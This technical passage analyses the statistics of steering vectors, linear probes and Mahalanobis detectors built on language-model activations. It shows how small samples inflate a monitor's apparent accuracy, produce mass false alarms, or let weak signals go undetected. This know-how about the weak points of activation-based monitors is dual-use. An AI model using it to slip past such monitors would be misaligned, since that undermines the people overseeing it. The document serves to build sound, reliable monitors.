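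A developer with only one dataset can split it in half, compute a vector from each half and measure their cosine, a. The vector from the full dataset has half the noise variance of either half's vector, so its cosine with the true direction is √(2a/(1 + a)). *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives the same formula for correlations between brain recordings and averages the result over many random splits. If the cosine between the halves is 0.82, the full vector's cosine with the true direction is about 0.95. Putting related prompts in different halves inflates this estimate, because the two vectors then share errors.

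Split halves also help in comparing different concepts. Sampling noise keeps the cosine between two estimates of the same direction below 1, and the cosine between halves shows how high a value to expect from samples of that size. If each concept's own halves have a cosine of only 0.6, a cosine of 0.6 between the two concepts doesn't show that their directions differ.

### The bias in comparing a subset with the full sample

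Comparing a subset's vector with a reference that contains the same examples overstates convergence, because the two vectors share some of their error. If the subset has n pairs and the reference has N, the expected cosine is about

√((1 + noise_N/‖δ‖²)/(1 + noise_n/‖δ‖²))

where noise_n and noise_N are the noise at each sample size. When n = N the cosine is exactly 1, even if the full dataset is far too small. With no true difference between the classes, it is √(n/N), so the curve rises smoothly towards 1 although there is nothing to converge to.

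With subsets of 150 pairs and a reference of 500, as in the thesis on 36 behaviours, the formulas predict these cosines:

| trace Σₚ/‖δ‖² | Subset against its reference | Subset against the true direction | Two separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| No true difference | 0.55 | none exists | 0 |

The bias is small for strong effects and large for weak ones, which are the cases where a developer most needs the test. If a behaviour's vector from 150 of the 500 pairs just reaches a cosine of 0.95 with the vector from all 500, its cosine with the true direction would be about 0.93, and vectors from two separate samples of 150 would have a cosine of about 0.86 with each other. Comparing vectors from separate samples avoids this bias.

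### Does a stable vector show what the model represents?

Even if we knew δ exactly, we would not know whether the model uses that direction to represent the property. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering experiments cannot settle this, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Their proof uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which the model's output scores change with each entry of the activation. Adding a small multiple αv to the activation changes the output scores by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this approximate change the same.

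The proof requires a direction v₀ that has no effect, and one may not exist. J has around 50,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, so it may have full rank, in which case every nonzero direction has an effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would need to have no effect for any prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath respond that directions with almost no effect are common, and estimate that they make up 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. But they calculated this figure from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, which shows where activations vary, not which directions affect the output. A covariance matrix from 200 examples has a rank of at most 199, so at least 95% of the dimensions would appear to have no variance in any model with 4,096 dimensions. (The 57 directions they counted would leave 98.6%, not 94%.) Quemy's experiments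 also showed that low-variance directions can matter a great deal for predicting text.

Their behavioural tests covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models. Adding random unit vectors perpendicular to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12–0.13 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. In a separate test, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on the kind of prompts used to build the vector. They attribute these larger differences to noisy classifiers.

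One would expect only small changes in the trait scores even if each trait had a single true direction. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.016 with any fixed direction, so adding it would barely move the activation along the true one. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, adding them changed the output scores by 54–105% as much as steering did, but the trait scores mostly did not reflect these changes. The tests do show that a vector can contain some noise and still steer, so successful steering is weak evidence that a direction is accurate.

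They also compared each steering vector with the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by no more than about 0.25 standard deviations. This comparison is more relevant than the random additions, because both vectors come from methods that people use. But vectors with a cosine of −0.54 point in partly opposite directions, and similar scores could mean that neither had much effect.

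*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* provides better evidence. The thesis built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. For some types, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference on most datasets. But vectors from different types had average cosines of 0.07–0.86 with each other, although the thesis found that they steered about equally well on average. Sampling noise cannot explain such large differences between stable vectors. Each type of prompt has its own δ, and more examples of one type only improve the estimate of that type's δ.

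Steering vectors with similar average effects can still affect individual inputs differently. In the same experiments, vectors from different prompt types mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, but often not on the same questions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, based on experiments with 100 concepts, that components perpendicular to the main direction can help or block steering, depending on the input.

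The direction that best detects a property can also differ from the one that best changes it. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes how a network can have one direction that distinguishes its inputs and another, causally independent one that controls its output. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-70B, the direction that best separated the activations was not the one that best controlled whether the model called a tool. A developer who wants to use a steering vector as a monitor therefore has to test how well it separates held-out inputs, even if it is stable and steers well.

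## Theory: linear probes, chance separation and lost accuracy

A linear probe depends on the class means and the covariance matrix, so errors in both reduce its accuracy. It also has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can fit labels unrelated to the activations.

### How often a probe can fit random labels

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, showed how many points a flat boundary can typically separate. His theorem counts the ways of labelling N points, with two labels, that allow a perfect separation. For a probe with d weights and a constant, the count is

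separable labellings = 2 × Σₖ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d

A straight line can separate all eight labellings of three points in a plane. It can separate 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, 32 of the 64 labellings of six points, and 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points. In d dimensions, a probe can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points.

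*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's argument, which adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of N points extends to the new point in two ways if a separating boundary can pass through that point, because tilting the boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Otherwise, the labelling extends in only one way. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so there are as many labellings that extend in two ways as there are separable labellings of N points in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step gives the formula.

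At d = 4,096 the halfway point is 8,194 examples, and the share of labellings a probe can fit drops sharply around it, from 98% at 8,000 points to 1% at 8,400. In the worked case, with n = 8,192, coin-flip labels have a 51% chance of being perfectly separable. Perfect training accuracy on fewer examples than this is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the property. With 1,600 prompts, as in Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak probe, a probe could fit any labels.

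The count requires the points to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when the points are not in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) gives the example of data on a union of two linear subspaces. Two prompts with identical activations also break the condition, because no probe can give them opposite labels.

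However, concentrating the variance in a few directions does not make chance separation less likely. Candès and Sur (2018) point out in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that stretching or squeezing the data along any direction leaves separable classes separable. A low-variance direction therefore gives a probe as much freedom to fit labels as a high-variance one, provided the probe can use large weights.

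37steps' *curse of dimensionality* objects that Cover's reasoning assumes all labellings are equally likely, which is not true of real labels. This is a good reason not to use the count to predict accuracy on new data. As a baseline for training accuracy, the count is if anything too low, because labels related to the activations are easier to separate than random ones.

Candès and Sur calculated how much easier for Gaussian activations. Let Y be the label, coded as 1 or −1, V the label times the activation's component along the informative direction, and Z an independent standard Gaussian variable. Perfect separation becomes almost certain in large samples once γ exceeds

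threshold = min over t₀ and t₁ of E[max(t₀Y + t₁V − Z, 0)²]

where E stands for an average. With balanced random labels the minimum is 0.5, which agrees with Cover. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, it falls to 0.255, so at d = 4,096 a probe can separate random labels on up to about 16,000 examples. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the classes were always separable when γ was above 0.28 and never when it was below 0.24. If only 1% of the labels are positive, the formula gives 0.052, or about 79,000 examples.

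A real difference between the classes also lowers the threshold. For two equal Gaussian classes that the best possible probe can distinguish with 84% accuracy, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.27. A probe could then fit roughly 15,000 training examples without error, although no probe can exceed 84% accuracy on new ones.

### What the estimated means and covariance cost

Accuracy on new data depends on the class separation, s, the distance between the class means in units set by the covariance within the classes:

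s² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Suppose that both classes are Gaussian with the same Σ. Rescaling the activations so that Σ = I leaves discriminant analysis unchanged and makes s the ordinary distance between the means. A probe with weights w then produces scores whose class means differ by w·δ, with a standard deviation of ‖w‖ in each class. If the threshold lies halfway between the two means,

accuracy = Φ(½ × s × cosine between w and δ)

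where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. With s = 2 and a perfect direction, the accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. Errors in the fitted probe reduce it by turning w away from δ.

The first source of error in the direction of w is noise in the estimated means. With n/2 examples per class and Σ = I, the noise in the difference of means has expected squared length 4d/n, or 4γ. By the same right-triangle argument as for steering vectors, the cosine between w and the true difference of means falls to 1/√(1 + 4γ/s²).

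Multiplying by S⁻¹ instead of Σ⁻¹ turns w again. For any fixed unit vector u, uᵀS⁻¹u tends to 1/(1 − γ) and the squared length of S⁻¹u tends to 1/(1 − γ)³, so the cosine of the angle between u and S⁻¹u tends to √(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, the estimated covariance alone turns the probe by 45 degrees.

The two errors are independent and nearly perpendicular, so the cosines multiply:

accuracy = Φ(½ × s × √((1 − γ)/(1 + 4γ/s²)))

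*On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) proves this limit and the separate limits for the means and the covariance. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* (Raudys, 1998) had already used the same two factors, and traces the large-d, large-n approach to a paper Raudys published in Russian in 1967. *Results in statistical discriminant analysis* (Raudys and Young, 2004) reviews the Soviet work on small training samples, most of which Western statisticians did not know.

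The table shows the accuracies for s = 2, where the best possible is 84%. Its last column is the accuracy that the fitted means and covariance imply.

| γ | Examples at d = 4,096 | Only means estimated | Only covariance estimated | Both estimated | Implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 409,600 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 40,960 | 83% | 83% | 82% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 8,192 | 79% | 76% | 72% | 96% |
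| 0.9 | 4,551 | 77% | 62% | 59% | over 99.99% |

At d = 4,096, it takes about 20,000 examples to get within five percentage points of the best possible accuracy and nearly 100,000 to get within one point. Σ affects these numbers only through s, so concentrating the variance in a few directions does not reduce them.

Unequal class sizes also introduce error, because noise in the smaller class's mean shifts the midpoint between the two estimated means and biases the threshold against that class. Suppose the worked case has 819 positives and 7,373 negatives, with s = 2. Wang and Jiang's formula then predicts that the probe will correctly classify 48% of new positives and 83% of new negatives. Their correction to the threshold brings both figures to 68%, compared with 72% for classes of equal size. Developers who set the threshold from the scores of held-out benign inputs avoid this bias because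 they don't use the midpoint.

### Why the fit overstates its own accuracy

A developer who doesn't know s might estimate it from the fitted means and covariance as ŝ² = vᵀS⁻¹v, where v is the measured difference of means. Noise adds 4γ to the squared distance between the means, and S⁻¹ inflates the result by 1/(1 − γ), so the estimate tends to

ŝ² = (s² + 4γ)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.5 and s = 2, ŝ² is 12, while the true s² is 4. Substituting ŝ for s in the accuracy formula for a perfect direction gives Φ(1.73), or 96%, for a probe whose accuracy on new data is 72%. If the classes do not differ, ŝ² tends to 4 at the same γ, and the formula gives 84% for a probe that performs at chance.

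Training accuracy is inflated in the same way. On the training examples, the two classes' mean scores differ by exactly ŝ², and the standard deviation within each class is ŝ. The classes are therefore ŝ standard deviations apart, and about 96% of the examples fall on the correct side of the threshold.

Solving for s² gives a correction, (1 − γ)ŝ² − 4γ. In the worked case its sampling error is about 0.2, so in most samples a developer would get a value between 3.8 and 4.2 and could predict the 72% without test data. The correction requires more assumptions than a held-out test. It assumes Gaussian classes, equal covariances and independent examples, so it is still too optimistic for prompts built from shared templates.

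### When ignoring the covariance wins

A mean-difference probe uses v itself as its weights, so it never inverts S. Wang and Jiang give its accuracy for equal classes as

accuracy = Φ(‖δ‖² / (2√(δᵀΣδ + (4/n) trace Σ²)))

If Σ = I, this equals the discriminant formula without the covariance factor. At γ = 0.5, the probe reaches 79% accuracy, compared with 72% for discriminant analysis. The probe is more accurate at every sample size because it loses nothing by ignoring correlations when there are none.

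For other covariance matrices, the mean-difference probe's error depends on the direction of the class difference. Raudys compares two 100-dimensional cases where the best possible error is 3%. In the first, every pair of entries has a correlation of 0.3, and the class difference lies along the direction of greatest variance. The probe reaches an error of 3.2% with only five examples per class. In the second, the correlations are slightly negative, and the class difference lies along the direction of least variance. The probe's error is 49.7% even with 200 examples per class. Discriminant analysis has an error of 5.8% in both cases, because its error depends only on s, d and n.

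Even with unlimited data, a mean-difference probe can fail badly. Suppose the variance is 1,000 along one direction and 1 along all the others, and the class means differ by 2 along the first direction and by 2 along one of the others. The ideal probe gives the noisy direction almost no weight and has 84% accuracy. The mean-difference probe weights both directions equally, so its score is mostly noise and its accuracy is 53%. The middle layers of the Qwen models that Quemy measured had one such dominant direction.

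Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, studied a compromise that keeps the variance of each entry and sets all covariances to zero. They compared the worst cases over a range of problems with a minimum separation s. As d/n grows without limit, the worst-case error of discriminant analysis with a pseudo-inverse rises to 50%. The worst-case error of their independence rule stays at or below

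1 − Φ(s√K/(1 + K))

as long as log d is small compared with n. Here K is the largest ratio between the highest and lowest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix.

The independence rule keeps at least 2√K/(1 + K) of the separation, which is that worst case divided by the ideal value, s/2. This minimum is 75% for K = 5, 35% for K = 30 and 20% for K = 100. Discriminant analysis keeps a share √(1 − γ) after estimating the covariance. Ignoring errors in the means, the independence rule is therefore certain to separate the classes better at γ = 0.5 if K is below about 6, and at γ = 0.9 if K is below about 38. It often does better at higher values of K too, since the bound describes the least favourable class difference. Bickel and Levina mention a leukaemia dataset with K of around 30 on which the independence rule did much better than discriminant analysis.

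Their theorem also assumes that the class means decay across the entries in a known pattern, which makes them easy to estimate. Fan and Fan show that without this assumption, the independence rule can do no better than guessing, because small errors in thousands of means add up. The factor for the means shows the same effect. With 41 examples in 4,096 dimensions, Σ = I and s = 2, a mean-difference probe is right only 54% of the time.

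Bickel and Levina's bound is not very informative for language models, whose eigenvalues can differ by a factor of thousands, so the two methods have to be compared on data. If the scores in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments are Gaussian, their AUROCs correspond to a separation of about 2.7 for the best covariance-adjusted direction and at most 1.7 for the difference of means, so the difference of means keeps at most 65% of the separation. By the √(1 − γ) rule, discriminant analysis without shrinkage would then outperform the difference of means whenever γ is below about 0.58. The worked case just meets this condition, and the advantage would be larger for the tasks where the difference of means did worse.

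### Logistic regression on separable data

Logistic regression avoids inverting S but has a different problem when γ is high. It minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))), where y is 1 or −1. If some w and b classify every training example correctly, scaling both up makes every term smaller. The loss then keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, so no finite w and b minimise it.

Logistic regression without a penalty has no solution when the training classes are perfectly separated, and Candès and Sur's threshold shows when to expect that. In the worked case with s = 2, γ = 0.5 is well above the threshold of 0.27, so there is no solution. Software still returns weights, but they depend on when the algorithm stopped or on a default penalty.

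Below the threshold a solution exists, but its weights are too large. Sur and Candès (2018) calculated by how much in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. Their main case has 4,000 examples and 800 dimensions (γ = 0.2), and the true log-odds have a variance of 5. The fitted weights are centred on 1.5 times their true values. This inflation alone would typically turn a true probability of 90% into a prediction of about 96%. At γ = 0.1, which satisfies the common rule of ten examples per variable, the factor is still 1.17.

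Inflation does not change the ranking of inputs, so it does not affect the AUROC. But a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed probability, such as 0.95, will reach that threshold too easily.

A second error, random noise around the inflated weights, makes the ranking worse. Based on the values that Sur and Candès report, the cosine between the fitted and true directions is 0.93 at γ = 0.1 (40,960 examples when d = 4,096) and 0.85 at γ = 0.2 (20,480 examples). Their theory assumes Gaussian features, but the predicted inflation also matched simulations with features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2, as in genetic data.

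### Signal and noise in a penalised probe

Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss guarantees a finite solution, because the penalty grows with the weights. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a probe learns when d and n are both large, by adapting a theorem from Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019).

The theorem assumes activations with Σ = I and a true direction u, a unit vector. The probability of the label 1 is g(κu·x), where g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and κ is the strength of the signal. Any fitted probe then has two parts:

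w = αu + noise of length σ, perpendicular to u

The number α is the weight the probe gives to the true direction, and σ measures how much it has learned from chance patterns in the training sample. As d and n grow with γ fixed, both converge to values that depend only on κ, γ and λ.

Three equations determine those values, together with a third unknown, c. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, let V = αZ₁ + σZ₂, and let η be the solution of η + c × g(η) = V. With g′ for the slope of g, the equations are

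γσ² = 2E[g(−κZ₁)(V − η)²]

γα = −2κE[g′(−κZ₁)η]

1 − γ + cλ = 2E[g(−κZ₁)/(1 + c × g′(η))]

V can be read as how far an example lies on the wrong side of a probe trained without it, and η as the same distance for a probe trained with it. The difference V − η is how much training on the example changes its own score, and c controls how large this change can be. The first equation relates the noise to the average squared change, because a probe that adjusts to fit individual examples also fits their random features. The second equation gives the signal, and the third makes c consistent with the sample size and the penalty.

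Accuracy depends only on the ratio α/σ:

accuracy = E[g(κZ₁)Φ(αZ₁/σ) + g(−κZ₁)(1 − Φ(αZ₁/σ))]

The cosine between the probe and the true direction is α/√(α² + σ²). As with steering vectors, the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples is about the square of that. In Sur and Candès's example with γ = 0.2 and no penalty, the cosine between two such probes is only 0.71.

A stronger penalty shrinks both α and σ, so its effect on the probe's direction depends on which shrinks faster. With a very strong penalty, the probe approaches the direction of the difference of means. At the signal strength in Sur and Candès's example, the cosine between that direction and the true one is 0.89 at γ = 0.1, 0.82 at γ = 0.2 and 0.67 at γ = 0.5. Without a penalty, the cosine was 0.93 at γ = 0.1 and 0.85 at γ = 0.2, and there was no solution at γ = 0.5. Gao and colleagues point out that accuracy can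 rise and then fall as λ increases, so the best penalty may lie between zero and a very strong one.

The assumption that Σ = I matters more here than for discriminant analysis. Rescaling the activations does not change an unpenalised probe, but it changes the effect of a penalty. On real activations, a ridge penalty mostly suppresses directions with little variance, because using them requires large weights. This can reduce the number of directions the probe has to learn, but it can also hide a property that lies in the suppressed directions. When Gao and colleagues varied n on real activations, accuracy largely followed the ratio n/d, as the theorem predicts, though they do not present the Gaussian model as an exact description of language models.

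### Why error peaks near n = d

The discriminant formula gives an accuracy of 50% at γ = 1, so a probe with as many examples as dimensions does no better than chance. With fewer examples, S has no inverse, but a probe that uses the pseudo-inverse does better than chance. Its accuracy therefore rises, falls and rises again as the training set grows.

For Σ = I and n below d, the Marchenko–Pastur law replaces the covariance factor √(1 − γ) with

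√(n/d) × √(1 − n/d)

The first part increases with n because the pseudo-inverse uses only as many directions as the sample spans. The second decreases because the smallest nonzero eigenvalues approach zero as n approaches d, and their reciprocals dominate the weights. *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) attributes this explanation to Raudys and Duin. With s = 2 and d = 4,096, the two probes compare as follows:

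| Examples | Discriminant probe | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 58% | 67% |
| 2,500 | 62% | 73% |
| 4,096 | 50% | 76% |
| 8,192 | 72% | 79% |
| 40,960 | 82% | 83% |

If a developer with 2,500 examples collected another 1,600, the discriminant probe's accuracy would fall from 62% to chance. The developer would need about 4,900 examples in total to get back to 62%.

Machine-learning researchers now call this pattern double descent, because the error falls twice. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, and credits Duin with the first such curves on real-world data in 2000. It also cites results in which linear support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, improved steadily without a peak in error. A logistic probe approaches the same boundary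 as its penalty shrinks toward zero, provided the classes are separable, so its accuracy need not collapse at n = d.

Other fitting methods can peak elsewhere. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports peaks at n greater than d for probes that minimise the squared hinge loss, which reaches zero once the probe separates the classes by a sufficient margin. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) reports that in the standard model of least-squares regression, the training error first reaches zero at n = d, and that an optimal ridge penalty removes the double descent.

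## Theory: Mahalanobis detectors and false alarms on new inputs

A Mahalanobis detector scores each input x as D²(x) = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄), so errors in S⁻¹ affect the scores of all inputs, including harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues brought the Mahalanobis method into deep learning in 2018 to detect inputs unlike a classifier's training data. The method fits one mean per class and one covariance matrix for all classes to activations from a layer of a trained network, usually the next-to-last (Ren, Fort and colleagues, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, 2021). A new input's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The theory is simplest with a single class of ordinary inputs.

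### Old and new inputs follow different laws

If ordinary activations are Gaussian and the true mean and Σ are known, D² has a chi-square distribution with mean d and variance 2d. At d = 4,096, its standard deviation is 91. Hardin and Rocke (1999), in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, set out what changes when the mean and covariance come from a sample. The answer depends on whether the input belonged to that sample. For the fitting examples,

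D² ~ ((n − 1)²/n) × Beta(d/2, (n − d − 1)/2)

where a Beta variable always lies between 0 and 1. The mean is (n − 1)d/n, just below d, and the variance is about 2d(1 − γ). For new inputs of the same kind,

D² ~ (d(n² − 1)/(n(n − d))) × F(d, n − d)

where an F variable is the ratio of two independent averages of squared standard Gaussians, with d terms in the numerator and n − d in the denominator. The mean is about d/(1 − γ) and the variance about 2d/(1 − γ)³. The scale factors above agree with those in Cerioli, Farcomeni and Riani (2013), *Robust distances for outlier-free goodness-of-fit testing*. Hardin and Rocke's preprint prints them upside down, although its means and variances are right.

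In the worked case, with n = 8,192, the distances of the fitting examples average 4,096, with a standard deviation of 64. The distances of new ordinary inputs average 8,196, with a standard deviation of 256.

The averages differ because each fitting example helps to determine S, which reduces its own distance. Let q be an example's distance when S comes only from the other examples. Adding the example to the sample reduces its distance to about q/(1 + q/n). If q and n are both 8,192, the distance falls by about half, to 4,096.

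The same formula limits the distance of any fitting example from the mean to at most (n − 1)²/n, which is 8,190 here. The average distance of a new ordinary input is above this limit.

A developer would not notice this from the fitting data. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the distances of the fitting examples always add up to (n − 1)d. Their average is therefore close to d whether or not the data are Gaussian, so an average near d is not evidence that the model fits.

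### Thresholds that flag everything

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the fitting examples exceed, which is about 4,200 in the worked case. That threshold is more than 15 standard deviations below the average score for new ordinary inputs, so the detector will flag practically all of them.

| γ | Examples at d = 4,096 | Fitting examples, mean ± SD | New ordinary inputs, mean ± SD | New ordinary inputs flagged |
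|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,096,000 | 4,096 ± 90 | 4,100 ± 91 | 5.5% |
| 0.01 | 409,600 | 4,096 ± 90 | 4,137 ± 92 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 40,960 | 4,096 ± 86 | 4,551 ± 106 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 8,192 | 4,096 ± 64 | 8,196 ± 256 | practically all |

With a hundred examples per dimension, the false positive rate is still more than twice the intended 5%. A threshold from the chi-square distribution also produces too many false positives, because it too assumes that the squared distance averages d.

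Using fitting examples as the negatives in a test also inflates the AUROC. In the worked case, new inputs would almost always score higher than fitting examples, so the AUROC would be nearly 1 even if the supposed anomalies were ordinary inputs.

Engineers who monitor factories have long used separate thresholds for old and new data. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives a threshold based on the Beta distribution for the measurements used to set up a chart and a threshold based on the F distribution for later measurements.

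Setting the threshold on fresh data solves the problem without a formula. A developer scores ordinary inputs that were not used to fit the detector and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed, which would be around 8,620 in the worked case. Neither these inputs nor future ones were used to compute S, so the false positive rate is right on average for any distribution, as long as the fresh inputs resemble those the detector receives in use.

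If no data can be spared, the developer can recover each fitting example's distance from the rest of the sample. For an example with distance D², let b = nD²/(n − 1)². Its distance under the mean and covariance of the other examples is then exactly

(n(n − 2)/(n − 1)) × b/(1 − b)

so nobody needs to refit the detector 8,192 times. Near-copies of the same prompt spoil this method, because leaving out one copy still leaves the others in the sample.

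*Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) takes the opposite approach in a text classifier. It adds each new input to the sample, recomputes the mean and covariance, and compares the resulting distance with a threshold from a Beta distribution. This gives the right false positive rate for Gaussian data. The recomputed distance is an increasing function of the ordinary distance, so both rank inputs in the same order.

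### The detection signal lost to a noisy inverse

Even with a correct threshold, a detector that uses an estimated Σ is less sensitive than one that uses the true Σ. Suppose anomalous inputs have the same covariance as ordinary ones, but their mean is shifted by a Mahalanobis distance s under the true Σ. If the detector uses the true Σ, the shift raises the average D² by s². The standard deviation of D² among ordinary inputs is √(2d), so the signal is s²/√(2d) standard deviations.

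With the fitted S, the shift raises the average by s²/(1 − γ), but the standard deviation grows to √(2d/(1 − γ)³). Dividing one by the other gives

signal = √(1 − γ) × s²/√(2d)

After rescaling the data so that Σ = I, the increase in the average depends on the mean of the inverse eigenvalues, and the standard deviation depends on their root mean square, which gives more weight to the largest values. At γ = 0.5 the mean is 2 and the root mean square is 2.83, so the detector keeps 2/2.83, or 71%, of its signal. *Testing the equality of multivariate means when p>n* (2019) gives a power formula with the same factor for Hotelling's test, which uses a Mahalanobis distance to compare the means of two samples.

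Allowing for the slightly wider spread of the anomalous scores, the AUROC is approximately

AUROC = Φ(√(1 − γ) × s²/(2√(d + s²)))

With s² = 200 and d = 4,096, the AUROC is 0.94 with the true Σ and 0.86 in the worked case. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector catches about 70% of anomalies with the true Σ and 47% in the worked case. Keeping 95% of the signal would take about 42,000 examples.

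An s² of 200 is a very large shift, with the means about 14 standard deviations apart. At s = 2, a probe along the right direction would have an AUROC of 0.92, but a Mahalanobis detector with the true Σ would have only 0.51. The detector adds up the random variation in all 4,096 directions, so a moderate shift along one of them barely changes the total. More fitting data cannot fix this, because the problem comes from not knowing in advance what an anomaly looks like.

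### Fewer examples than dimensions

When n is d or less, S has no inverse, and some software substitutes the pseudo-inverse. If the centred examples span n − 1 dimensions, every fitting example then has exactly the same distance, (n − 1)²/n, which is 1,598 for 1,600 examples. The pseudo-inverse rescales the sample to have equal variance in every direction it spans. With so few points, this places all of them at the same distance from the mean, so the fitting scores can't be used to identify unusual examples.

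New inputs can score above or below the value shared by all the fitting examples. When Σ = I, the average distance of new inputs is about n²/(d − n). For 1,600 examples and d = 4,096, that is about 1,025, with a standard deviation of about 46, so a threshold at 1,598 would almost never raise an alarm. With 3,000 examples, new inputs average about 8,200 while the fitting examples all score 2,998, so a threshold set the same way flags every new input. New inputs and fitting examples score about the same when n is near d/2. This point can be elsewhere for other covariance matrices, because stretching the activations changes distances computed with the pseudo-inverse but not those computed with a true inverse.

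Fresh data again correct the threshold, but the detector still does not respond to any movement outside the span of its fitting examples, however large. An anomaly detector should do the opposite, because a large movement in a direction where ordinary inputs hardly vary is strong evidence that something has changed.

When Σ = I and the shift is in a random direction, the detector keeps a fraction √(n/d) × √(1 − n/d) of the ideal signal, the same fraction as a pseudo-inverse probe. This fraction peaks at 50% when n = d/2 and falls to zero as n approaches d, so adding examples beyond d/2 can make the monitor worse.

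### Heavy tails

Real activations are not exactly Gaussian. If they are mixtures of independent entries with heavier tails, the average distances stay about the same but their spread increases. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions* (Robinson and Latimer, 2025) gives the variance, which has an extra term proportional to the excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a Gaussian). In the worked case, an excess kurtosis of 3 would raise the standard deviation from 256 to about 339, so a shift with s² = 200 would stand out by 1.2 standard deviations instead of 1.6.

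Variation in the overall length of activations weakens detection more, because it affects every direction at once and so does not average out over the dimensions. A 10% standard deviation in length produces a standard deviation of roughly 20% in squared distance, which is about 1,600 in the worked case. The same shift would then amount to only a quarter of a standard deviation.

Thresholds from Gaussian theory are especially unreliable here when the dimension is high. If activations follow a multivariate t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has moderately heavy tails, a chi-square threshold meant to flag 1% of inputs would flag about 4% in 5 dimensions and about a third in 4,096, even if the developer knows the true mean and covariance.

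Cerioli and colleagues show that such tails are easily mistaken for real anomalies. They compared 1,000 points from this t distribution in 5 dimensions with a Gaussian sample in which 70 of 1,000 points had a shifted mean. Standard outlier plots led to similar conclusions for both samples, with about the same number of points labelled as outliers. A threshold set on fresh data still gives the intended false positive rate when activations are heavy-tailed, but it has to be higher, so the detector misses more anomalies.

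Anomalies in the fitting data cause a related problem because they stretch S towards themselves. Hardin and Rocke describe a dataset of 75 points in three dimensions with 14 planted outliers. The usual mean and covariance reveal only one of the outliers, while estimates from whichever subset of about half the points has the most compact covariance reveal all 14. Using a subset leaves fewer examples for the estimates. In the worked case, the recommended subset would have 6,144 examples, which raises γ from 0.5 to 0.67.

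### Several clusters

Ordinary prompts may form separate clusters, for example by language or task. A single mean and covariance then cover the gaps between clusters as well as the clusters themselves. An input halfway between two clusters can have a smaller Mahalanobis distance than a typical member of either, even though no ordinary input resembles it.

Lee and colleagues' method gives each class its own mean but estimates one covariance matrix from all the examples, so γ hardly changes. But clusters may have different covariances. Wang and colleagues measured very different spectra for Chinese text and computer code, so one matrix is unlikely to suit both.

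*Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (Dua, Yang and colleagues, 2022) instead fits a separate covariance matrix to each cluster, so the sample size that matters is the number of examples in that cluster. The same is true of the Beta law that *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) applies to each cluster. Splitting the 8,192 examples of the worked case into two equal clusters leaves 4,096 in each, too few for either covariance matrix to have an inverse.

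When clusters differ in size, a single threshold also gives the smaller cluster a higher false-alarm rate. Suppose two distant clusters have 40,960 and 8,192 fitting examples. New ordinary inputs would have an average score of about 4,551 in the larger cluster and 8,196 in the smaller one. Nearly all false alarms would then come from the smaller cluster, even if the overall rate were exactly 5%. A developer can avoid this by using fresh data to set a separate threshold for each cluster.

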